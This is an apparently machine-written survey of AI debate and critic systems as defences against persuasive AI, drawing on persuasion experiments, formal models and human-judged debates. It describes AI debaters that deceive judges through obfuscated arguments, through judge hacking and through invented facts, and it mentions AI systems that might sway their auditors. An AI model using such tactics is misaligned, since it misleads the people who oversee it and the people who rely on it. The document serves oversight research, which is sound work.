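# AI-generated counterarguments and critique assistants as a defence against persuasive AI

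## The problem of persuasive AI and the proposal to answer it with a critic

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe or do through argument and information. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can converse in text on almost any subject and defend almost any position. They are useful to political campaigns, charities and advertisers, but also to fraudsters and governments that run covert propaganda. In experiments, the best of these models now change people's minds more than champion debaters do.

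One proposed defence against persuasive AI is a second AI system that responds when a persuasive message reaches someone, for example with a counterargument, a warning or a missing fact. The idea is borrowed from the courtroom, where neither advocate has to be impartial so long as each has an opponent.

In this report, the *persuader* is the AI system or person that argues for a conclusion, the *critic* is the AI system that answers the persuader, and the *reader* is the person who must decide what to believe. Researchers also study *debate*, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a *judge* decides between them. The judge has the reader's role but may be a model.

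### How persuasive the models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports the hardest test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people over four experiments. In the three experiments on attitudes, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a human or a model, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the shift with that of a control group, who chatted with a model about something non-political.

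The study gave its human persuaders several advantages. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and their median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

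| Human persuaders | Their shift, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the best of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect no higher than the AI's. Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them their old transcripts and what the AI would have written at each point. Afterwards they were about one point more persuasive, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

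When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. It is still unclear why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a given reader, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

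The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with readers' feeling that they had learned a lot. These findings are a good argument for giving readers help. But if a large number of claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true, a critic that replies with thirty claims of its own may persuade readers in the same way, without leaving them better informed.

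An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined where this persuasive power comes from by having 19 models argue about 707 political issues with people in the UK. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the number as more than 42,000. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had tuned them differently after the initial training. Using information about the individual reader, which worried people most after the Cambridge Analytica affair, added less than one point. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

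Two of the results matter for defence. First, the tuning and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate, so an operator who asks only for persuasion will tend to get falsehoods too, which would give a fact-checking critic errors to catch. Second, a small, freely downloadable model can be made as persuasive as a far larger commercial one. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a reader's opinion, generated at least a dozen candidates at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. Rules that bind a handful of big companies would not cover such a persuader, which is part of the appeal of a defence that readers use themselves.

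For scale, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The figures are not strictly comparable, because votes move less readily than opinions on a policy scale. In a direct comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and also found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

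### Why the effects are hard to find outside experiments

These shifts fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their 2026 participants five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. In their fourth experiment, the AI had raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers for Save the Children, out of a £1 bonus, but four and a half months later neither had any detectable influence on a new decision to give.

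Experiments also give persuaders a person who has agreed to listen, which is hard to get elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

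Since no chatbot can force its users into an open argument, the three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right, though the stealth figure reflects both how well covert argument works and how seldom people bring up economic policy with a chatbot. The result might differ for a subject that users raise every day. The finding is mildly encouraging for the idea of a critic, because the persuasion that worked was open and contained a definite message to answer, while the covert kind, which a critic would struggle even to notice, did little.

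Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that real-world effects have yet to appear. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Shortly before the vote, CBS News (2026) reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that some campaigns had also tried chatbots that text voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them. In one such campaign, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied. Tadepalli also says that none of the five foreign influence operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience.

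The election result is weak evidence. Advertisements are one-way messages, which persuade less than conversations do even in the laboratory, and a polling error of four points can have many causes. The reply rate is more informative, because it allows a rough estimate of the effect. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, about what the AI achieved in the Oxford experiments, the average shift across all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the difficulty of reaching voters by separating whether a message gets through to a voter from whether the voter accepts it. As Simon reports its figures, AI persuasion is cheaper than ordinary campaigning, but not dramatically so, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included,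 against $100.

Scarce attention protects people less from chatbots they already use than from unfamiliar ones, however. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, about politics among other things, and those chatbots do not have to win their attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention a smaller group, the people who audit AI systems. Auditors have to pay attention to a system's output as part of their job, and a system with aims of its own might try to sway their judgment.

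### Where the proposal came from

The idea of using AI to counter persuasive AI is older than most of these measurements. Part of the worry behind it is that developers can more easily train a model to persuade than to explain things correctly. To train a model to persuade, they need only a record of whether people changed their minds, which is what the reply-picking model in the 2025 experiments learned from. To train it to explain things correctly, someone has to know the right answer, and on contested political or moral questions there may be nobody whose answer everyone accepts.

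In *Project ideas*, a list of work worth doing before AI transforms society, Lukas Finnveden (2024) asked for systems that would defeat persuasion attempts "by spotting and flagging dishonest conversation tactics". He expected people to hand much of their reading to personal assistants anyway, and thought these assistants could be crucial in protecting them from outside persuaders. The assistants might check facts constantly, supply relevant statistics unasked, and search a person's views for contradictions.

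The list also points to a method from Tom Davidson, another writer on AI risk, for training a critic to recognise arguments that persuade equally well whether their conclusion is true or false. If a confident anecdote sways readers as often towards a falsehood as towards a truth, it gives them no evidence about whether a claim is true. Researchers can look for such arguments on questions with known answers, and Finnveden hoped that the resulting advice would carry over to questions without known answers, though this needs testing. Debate is a related idea, meant to let people supervise AI on questions that they could not easily settle alone, and Finnveden wanted researchers to try it on controversial topics as well as technical ones.

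Finnveden also had reservations. Some people will ask their assistants to shield them from views that they now find reprehensible but that may be correct, and might then never change their minds. Communities might pressure their members into using such filters, with the same effect. A footnote adds that defending against manipulation may be harder than manipulating people. To address part of this, Finnveden proposes that people agree on which AI methods to trust before anyone knows which side those methods will favour, because afterwards the losing side will have a reason to deny that they are reliable.

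In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlined two tools of this kind. One would extend context notes from single platforms to content everywhere, and the other would highlight misleading rhetoric as people read. Forethought has since warned about misplaced trust in such tools.

### The forms a critic can take

Suppose a chatbot urges a town's residents to close their public swimming pool, arguing that the neighbouring town closed its own and saved £2 million. A critic could answer in several ways, and the reader would have to do something quite different with each.

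A *full rebuttal* makes the case for the other side: schools depend on the pool, older residents stay healthy because of it, and the savings will disappear into other budgets. This gives the reader two cases to weigh, but a critic of this kind is also a persuader and, like any other, can persuade readers by the number of its arguments. A *flaw list* covers only the flaws in the original message. For example, it might note that the £2 million came from a single land sale and had nothing to do with running costs, while leaving open whether the pool should close. Its claims are narrower and usually easier to check.

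A *warning on tactics* alerts the reader that the chatbot is citing many figures without sources, or pressing for a signature tonight. It need not mention swimming pools, and it can arrive before the persuader has made any claims. Its weakness is that people with a good case also press and exaggerate, so an accurate warning can still push the reader away from a true conclusion.

A *balanced summary* is a single text that sets out the considerations on each side. It risks *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A *context note* is a short, sourced note attached to a post that may mislead. In this case, it might link to the neighbouring town's accounts. Everyone who sees the post sees the same note, so it cannot adapt to a particular reader's doubts as a private assistant can, but outsiders can inspect it far more easily.

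Suppose the critic succeeds, and a resident stops believing in the £2 million. The resident may have opened the accounts and found the land sale. This is *checking*, using a critique to find something one can verify for oneself. Or the critic may have sounded confident and come from a company the resident likes. This is *deference*, accepting a critique because of who or what gave it, and it protects the resident only while the critic is right. An observer would see the same change in belief either way. The main question about AI critics is therefore whether they help people evaluate arguments or only move people's trust from the persuader to the critic. Measuring a fall in belief doesn't answer this question, because a critic that made people doubt everything would also produce one. A better measure is *discernment*, believing true claims more than false ones.

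Another question is how strong the critic must be relative to the persuader. The *capability gap* is the difference in relevant skill between persuader and critic, or between either of them and the reader. If the critic has to match the persuader, the defence becomes an arms race that the public, with ordinary assistants, may well lose to a campaign that can afford the best model. If the critic only has to point out one false number, a much weaker one might be enough.

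Whoever controls a critic picks the model, writes its instructions and decides which messages get an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that the companies behind persuasive AI could give one side an advantage in a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A critic's owner has similar power and can use it without making a false statement, by answering one side's claims promptly and leaving the other side's unanswered.

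## Theory: when an opposing argument helps a reader find the truth

If a critic's owner leaves one side's claims unanswered, readers may infer that those claims are sound. This inference is justified to the extent that the critic reliably challenges false claims and rarely challenges true ones.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability *p* of being true before hearing from the critic. The critic examines the claim and either presents a convincing flaw or stays silent. It finds a convincing flaw in false claims at a rate *h* (for hits) and in true claims at a rate *f* (for false alarms), since an objection can be convincing and still be mistaken. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability that the claim is true once the critic has presented a flaw:

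P(true | flaw) = pf / (pf + (1 − p)h)

If a critic with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2 reviews 100 claims, half of them true (p = 0.5), it presents flaws in 40 of the 50 false claims and 10 of the 50 true ones. Of the 50 claims it criticises, 10 are true, so a criticism should lower the reader's belief in a claim from 0.5 to 0.2. Of the 50 it doesn't criticise, 40 are true, so silence should raise belief to 0.8. But if the owner has told the critic never to answer the mayor, its silence about the mayor's claims is no evidence that they are true, and a reader who doesn't know about the instruction will trust the mayor too much.

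Let h be the probability that the critic reports a flaw in a false claim, and f the probability that it reports one in a true claim. For a given starting belief, how far a reported flaw should move the reader depends only on the ratio of h to f. When h = f, a rebuttal carries no information, however good it sounds, because the critic is just as likely to produce one against a true claim. A persuader that is more capable than the critic hides its errors well, which lowers h. If h = 0.3 and f = 0.2, a reader who starts with a belief of 0.5 should lower it only to 0.4 when the critic reports a flaw, and raise it only to about 0.53 when the critic reports none.

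A more skilled critic will find more of the real flaws, but it can also build better cases against true claims, so more skill does not automatically help the reader. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the design of AI debates, warns that a model trained to argue against proposals may learn clever arguments that convince people against almost anything. Such a model's h and f would both be close to 1. The essay's proposed solution is to assume that every bad objection has a flaw that somebody can explain, and to have another system look for it.

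### Checking and deferring

To defer sensibly to a critic, a reader has to know h and f, and hardly anyone does. Both rates vary with the subject and the opponent, so a critic with an excellent record against careless social media posts may do badly against the best persuader available. If a reader assumes rates of 0.8 and 0.2 when the true ones are 0.3 and 0.2, their belief in a claim will fall to 0.2 after an objection, when it should fall only to 0.4. The same assumption does more harm if the critic's true rates are h = f = 0.8, because the reader will then doubt four claims in five, whether true or false, and become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart.

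A reader who checks does not need to know these rates, because they use the critique only to find where to look. The table compares checking with deferring for three critics. In this comparison, half of all claims are true, and the reader rejects a claim if an objection stands and accepts it otherwise. Checking always confirms genuine flaws and exposes nine in ten mistaken objections.

| Critic | h | f | Correct verdicts if the reader defers | Correct verdicts if the reader checks |
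|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 89% |
| Outmatched by the persuader | 0.3 | 0.2 | 55% | 64% |
| Objects to true and false claims alike | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 86% |

The indiscriminate critic is nearly as useful as the strong critic to a reader who checks its objections, but useless to a reader who defers to it. Checking removes false alarms, so bad objections do little harm as long as the real flaws are also raised. Checking doesn't recover flaws that the critic missed, so the outmatched critic doesn't help either reader much. A critic should therefore search widely for flaws if its readers will check, and raise only objections that are quite likely to be correct if they will defer.

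The figures overstate the benefit of checking because they leave out the time and effort it takes. Few people will look up eighty objections to find out which forty are real. Readers also can't easily check some flaws themselves. In the swimming pool example, a resident can read a line in the accounts but cannot easily test a forecast of how many pensioners will stop exercising. Even when an objection is correct and the flaw is visible, a judge may not use it. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues read debates that an AI judge had got wrong. On logic questions, the losing side had often identified the mistake correctly, but the judge had failed to use the point.

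The distinction between checking and deferring also applies to AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates judges that check a critic's statements from those that treat them as testimony to summarise. The critic helped only when the judge checked its statements and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

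### Economic models of competing persuaders

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In its model, persuaders can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present.

Under that rule, a sceptical reader may not need a critic. Suppose a car dealer has an inspection certificate that rates the car from one to five stars, and the buyer knows the certificate exists. A dealer with a five-star car will show it. A buyer who sees no certificate can therefore rule out five stars, which gives a dealer with a four-star car a reason to show the certificate too. The same reasoning continues down to one star. The buyer learns the truth from a single self-interested dealer by assuming the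 worst about anything the dealer withholds.

To reason like this, the buyer must know what evidence exists and what the dealer wants. Readers of a persuasive message often know neither. A resident who has never heard of the land sale cannot notice that the chatbot left it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty. A judge who hears from only one adviser and sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether the adviser is honest and has none to show, or is dishonest and hiding it.

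Competition does not always help such a reader. Two building firms might argue about whether to refurbish the pool or rebuild it, while neither mentions that a cheap repair would do. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, any fact that hurts one of them helps another, who will bring it up. The reader then needs much less knowledge and suspicion. A critic whose only aim is to defeat the persuader comes close to meeting this condition, provided the persuader can reply, since the critic has no reason to mention facts that help the persuader.

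The assumption that readers can verify facts is harder to satisfy. AI persuaders invent facts, and readers in the Oxford experiments mostly failed to notice, so the model does not apply to those readers. A critic could help satisfy the assumption by making invented facts easier to expose, for example by linking to the relevant line of the accounts. This may be more useful than supplying rival facts, which the reader would also have to verify.

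The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica analysed a different kind of competition in 2017. Their persuaders choose what to investigate, like a council that commissions a survey knowing that everyone will see the result. Each persuader can add to what the reader knows but can't take away what another has revealed. A persuader who would gain from the reader knowing more will supply the missing information, so an outcome is stable only if nobody wants to reveal anything further. Competition therefore tends to increase disclosure, as long as each persuader has a wide enough choice of investigations. *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a laboratory experiment, partly supports this. Adding a second persuader increased the total information revealed and the earnings of the person being persuaded, but the two persuaders still didn't reveal everything.

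This result probably does not carry over fully to AI persuaders, because the reader in the model has unlimited attention. A real reader may well stop thinking about a damaging fact once a chatbot has answered it with thirty new claims, even though the fact is still available.

An additional source can also leave a reader worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Each source expects that better information from someone else will, on average, move the reader towards what that source already believes, so it has less reason to disclose its own evidence. For instance, a newspaper might cut its fact-checking because it expects readers to have an AI critic. When concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, the effect can reverse, so that each source's openness encourages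 the other's. If the model is right, penalties for fabrication would complement an AI critic, but a critic that relies on others to do expensive research might partly displace that research.

### How a debate could take a judge beyond their own knowledge

The economic models assume that a reader can understand the evidence once it is presented. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked whether an opponent could also help with questions too complicated for the judge. They were then at OpenAI, looking for a way to train AI systems on work that people cannot assess directly.

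In this version of debate, two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. Each system learns to do whatever wins, so the method produces honest systems only if honesty is the winning strategy.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason, so the debate should continue until neither side expects to change the judge's mind again. Many proposed critics stop after a single objection, with no reply from the persuader.

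A counting problem, which Irving and colleagues use in a more general form, shows the method's power more clearly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25, and the judge has no time to count. Alice must say how many lie below 50 and how many from 50 upwards, and she gives 15 and 11. If her total is false, at least one of these numbers must be false, and Bob points to the 11. She divides that range in the same way, Bob points to a false half again, and after a few more rounds they are arguing about a single number, say 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and knows that Alice's original answer was wrong. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have found no false half to point to. Each round halves the range, so 100 numbers take about seven rounds and a billion take about thirty.

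Computer scientists can describe precisely how much an opposing argument helps a judge. A judge working alone can settle only problems that they can solve in a reasonable time. If one system shows the judge an answer, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are easy to check. Each further exchange of arguments extends the range, and Irving and colleagues prove that with enough exchanges a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy for what might happen with human judges.

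Irving and colleagues base their hopes for real debates on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting. The argument for it is that a liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to decide against a debater who makes a single misleading point, even if the opponent leaves all the other points unanswered.

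Under this rule, a critic facing a message with 37 factual claims would have to refute only one. Ordinary readers don't follow the rule, and often they would be wrong to. If the critic refutes the £2 million figure, a resident may reasonably think that the other 36 claims still justify closing the pool. The rule suits arguments in which every step must be correct better than arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. For the second kind, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find arguments of this kind hard to judge.

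A demonstration in the paper shows why the debaters have to commit to an answer. The judge was a simple program that tried to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong answer. Someone talking to a persuasive chatbot faces this harder version, because the chatbot can drop a failing claim and switch to another.

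Debate also requires opponents of similar strength. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is too strong, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. In training, developers can avoid this by having a model argue against a copy of itself, but members of the public cannot choose the persuader that a campaign sends them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models when honesty wins, predicts that a stronger debater will sometimes win from the weaker side of a question, as stronger players do in Go. A losing debater may also complicate the argument on purpose, since confusion gives it some chance of winning.

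Lies may not be easier to refute than to tell when the audience is a busy person. An AI persuader can write a reply full of figures almost instantly, but a reader would need much longer to check even one of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that supports the same doubt. In the study, panels of AI judges discussed debates among themselves. In three-member panels with little variety, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while judges who alone held the wrong answer gave it up in only 17.7%. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, so the result is probably better evidence about conformity among similar judges than about lies in general.

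### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of Alice's answer was false. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often keep the opponent from knowing where the error is. Their team had people debate physics questions before human judges, and revised the rules several times to stop tricks. The team made debaters who avoided precise answers state separate claims that the opponent could challenge, and introduced a form of cross-examination to catch inconsistencies when debaters used ambiguous wording and reinterpreted it later. They had no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate.

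Barnes and Christiano give a deliberately simple example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a code-breaking challenge. The honest debater runs a reliable mathematical test showing that the number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but the test does not reveal what they are. The dishonest debater says that the number has no such divisors, arguing that there are none below a certain value X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Anyone who could do so reliably, for any X, could use this ability to solve the challenge by finding the divisors.

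The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. If the judge samples steps from each argument, every step of the honest one will be correct, and so will nearly every step of the dishonest one. If a 1,000-step argument has one error, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano think that an honest debater could probably get around this example by persuading the judge that mistakes in the honest proof would be easier to find. But they worry that the trick works much more widely. A dishonest debater can pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected so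 many plausible falsehoods that almost any conclusion follows from them. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied.

Obfuscation pushes h in the formula down towards f. A critic that has to name a specific error in an obfuscated argument will rarely find it. If the critic only has to claim that there is an error somewhere, it can do so against any long argument, sound or unsound, so the reader learns nothing from the claim unless they already trust the critic. The reader therefore has nothing to check and can only defer.

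Obfuscated arguments are probably a less serious problem for everyday persuasion than for the supervision of advanced AI. Most political messages are lists of fairly simple claims whose errors can be found. Barnes and Christiano say that obfuscation is less clearly useful in free conversation, where a dishonest debater has easier methods, such as ambiguity and changing the subject. Obfuscation matters more when a persuader argues from an economic model or a long statistical analysis. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure that such an argument is wrong yet unable to write a refutation that a layperson could verify at every step.

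### Two replies and what they assume

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have tried to repair the theory in two stages. They began with the PSPACE result's assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. In the simplest case, one debater writes out its reasoning in full, the other names a step that it disputes, and the judge rules on that step alone. This makes the debate efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

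The method assumes that the honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an explanation of this research, points out that this can be impossible even when the AI's reasoning is short. A system may rely on a concept that it can apply in one step but that would take millions of simple steps to justify to a layperson. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts without writing out the whole argument, as Alice and Bob did with the primes, and in that situation an obfuscated argument can defeat an honest critic.

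*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic does not need to locate the error. One system, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each of them a probability of being true. The prover must then choose an estimate to contest, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. In the 1,000-step argument with one hidden error, the estimator can honestly give every step a probability of 99.9%, because it cannot locate the error. The prover cannot locate it either, so it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong, and the conclusion remains in doubt.

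The guarantee assumes *stability*, meaning that the honest side has an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the probability estimates. A long argument in which every step must hold does not meet this assumption. If a sound argument has 1,000 independent steps, lowering the estimate for each from certainty to 99.9% lowers the probability that all of them hold to about 37%. A true claim can therefore lose if no more stable argument supports it. As a defence against persuasion, a system that fails to accept some truths is safer than one that accepts well-disguised falsehoods, but it would also put people with correct but intricate arguments at a disadvantage.

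### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Both repairs still depend on a person ruling correctly on the last small claim, which people do not always do. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs, and listed a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy.

Voting helps with careless mistakes. If three judges each get 10% of claims wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three misjudge the same 10% of claims because they share a misconception, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and a panel of a hundred would do no better. Belief bias, which voting was supposed to correct, is often shared in this way, so voting helps least with it.

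Debate can then make a shared error much more damaging than its frequency suggests, because the debaters influence which small claim reaches the judge. A dishonest debater who knows which claims the judge tends to get wrong can steer the debate towards them. If such a claim is nearly always available, errors on 10% of claims could decide almost every debate. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata study this problem, which they call judge hacking, in a 2026 paper. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that juries whose members make different mistakes might reduce the risk.

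Some early evidence supports diverse juries. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied AI judges from 58% to 64% but did not improve the accuracy of panels of similar judges. Further argument may also make up for some of a judge's weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training with a deliberately weakened AI judge that was given an extra rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge without it.

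However, a person reading alone has no jury, and a mass persuader can exploit any mistake that many people share, even without knowing anything about individual readers. One such mistake may be believing whoever lists more facts.

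## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Nobody can work out from theory alone how often ordinary people will side with the honest debater, so researchers have tested this since 2022. In most of these experiments, the debate is about a question with two possible answers, and the judge does not know which is right. The researchers report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct.

To find out what the opponent contributes, most teams also run *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one of the answers unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant argues for the right answer half the time and may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge reads about the same amount per round in both conditions.

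Consultancy resembles a persuader working alone, while debate adds a critic of equal strength. Since the persuader is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes or always doubts the persuader scores 50%. A critic can therefore raise accuracy only by helping the judge tell when the persuader is right.

The comparison does not show whether a critic helps judges through its rebuttals or merely by presenting a second side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes double consultancy, a condition that separates these effects. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser has seen the other's case. The main experiments with human judges did not include this condition.

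### Quotations the judge can trust

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 online workers questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The workers had 90 seconds with each story, which was not enough time to read it. In some rounds they also saw short excerpts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and in others they saw both the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. The excerpts made people more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

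Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so rebuttals might have helped. Parrish and colleagues added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and still found no benefit. Judges were right about 72% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 75% of the time with excerpts alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

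Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Only the debaters could read it, and they could reveal short passages that the software marked as genuine quotations. When the debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters did and was bad at defending wrong answers. As a dishonest consultant, it deceived judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

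Better AI debaters soon restored the advantage. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. In a larger set of tests with AI judges, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. If this holds elsewhere, people have less to fear from more persuasive AI as long as the AI that critiques it improves too.

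Much of this benefit probably depends on the quotations. In a survey of the judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. AI judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and best when debaters could quote but not argue. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to settings where debaters can offer evidence that the judge can verify. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

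Checking took almost no effort with the quotation tool, because the software had already compared each passage with the text. When a critic only links to a source, the reader has to make that comparison.

The opponent seems to have helped mainly by bringing out evidence that a lone adviser, or consultant, would hide. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% of the text per session against 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultants. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy sessions, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 74%.

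Rebuttal may have mattered less. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater had seen the other's argument. Letting human judges question the debaters also made no difference to accuracy. A critic that supplies the missing evidence may therefore provide most of the benefit of a long debate, at least where such evidence exists.

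### Judges who already hold a view

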